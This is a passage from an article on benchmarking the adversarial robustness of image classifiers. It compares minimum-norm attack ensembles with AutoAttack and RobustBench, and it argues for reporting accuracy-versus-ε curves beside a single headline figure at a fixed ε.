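|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | −0.9 points | +0.6 points | 219 to 3,682 |
| ℓ2 | +1.0 points | +1.5 points | 372 to 7,006 |
| ℓ∞ | −0.3 points | −0.2 points | 192 to 6,691 |

The gain was clearest under ℓ2, where even the smallest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models. On one ImageNet network, accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the largest ensemble. Under ℓ∞, the norm that most defences target, the largest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on only five of the 13.

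The comparison at 12,000 queries is uneven because AutoAttack used far fewer on every model. AutoAttack stops working on an image as soon as it succeeds, while a minimum-norm attack keeps searching for a smaller change. However, a test at one ε favours AutoAttack, because it targets a single ε and the ensembles target the whole curve. An evaluator who wants results at several values of ε would have to run AutoAttack once for each.

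### A pool without black-box attacks

These ensembles are limited mainly because all their attacks need gradients. On a network like k-WTA, whose gradients are misleading, every attack in the pool may fail for the same reason. The whole curve would then be too high, and a larger query limit might not help. AutoAttack includes the black-box attack Square as a check, and RobustBench's warning depends on Square. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles can't faithfully evaluate defences with masked gradients and suggest adding black-box attacks to the pool.

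Their tests probably understate this problem because they used adversarially trained networks, many of them from RobustBench, whose entry rules are meant to exclude defences that hide their gradients. Good results on such networks don't show how well the ensembles would work against an unusual new defence.

Optimality scores are also relative to the attacks in the pool. A score of 99% shows that an ensemble comes close to the best results of those attacks, but those results may not be close to the true minimum distances. Scionis and colleagues propose a shortcut with a similar limitation. They reject a new model if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an older model's curve after 12,000, since more queries could only lower the new model's curve further. But the older model's curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it by more than it lowers the new model's.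 The shortcut saves computation when comparing models under one ensemble, but it doesn't prove that the new model is less robust.

### One standard figure or a curve

Much of RobustBench's value comes from keeping the attack and the budget fixed, which makes results from 2020 and 2026 comparable. Croce and colleagues contrast the benchmark with RobustML, an earlier site that relied entirely on outside researchers, who didn't test defences often enough to keep it up to date. RobustBench's automatic test takes little compute and gives every entry a comparable figure, even if nobody takes a special interest in it.

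A fixed ε also suits a claim about a particular threat model. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes of up to 8/255, its accuracy at 8/255 tests that claim. An area under a curve would also include results at budgets the claim doesn't cover.

Few users of these networks have a reason to care about exactly 8/255. That budget is a convention, and many defences are trained at the same budget that the leaderboard tests. The curve shows whether such a network's accuracy falls gently or collapses just beyond that budget, which a single figure leaves out. Scionis and colleagues make a strong case for reporting the curve.

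Their case for ranking models by the DOI is weaker. Like robust accuracy at one ε, the DOI is a single figure, so it doesn't show where models' robustness curves cross. It avoids the choice of a single budget, but weighting every budget equally is also a choice, and that weighting gives the most influence to the images that are hardest to fool.

It is better to keep worst-case accuracy at a stated ε as the headline figure and print the curve of accuracy against ε beside it. Running AutoAttack at half and twice the usual ε, in addition to the standard run, gives a rough curve. The run at the larger ε takes less compute than the standard one because fewer images are still correctly classified when the later attacks begin.
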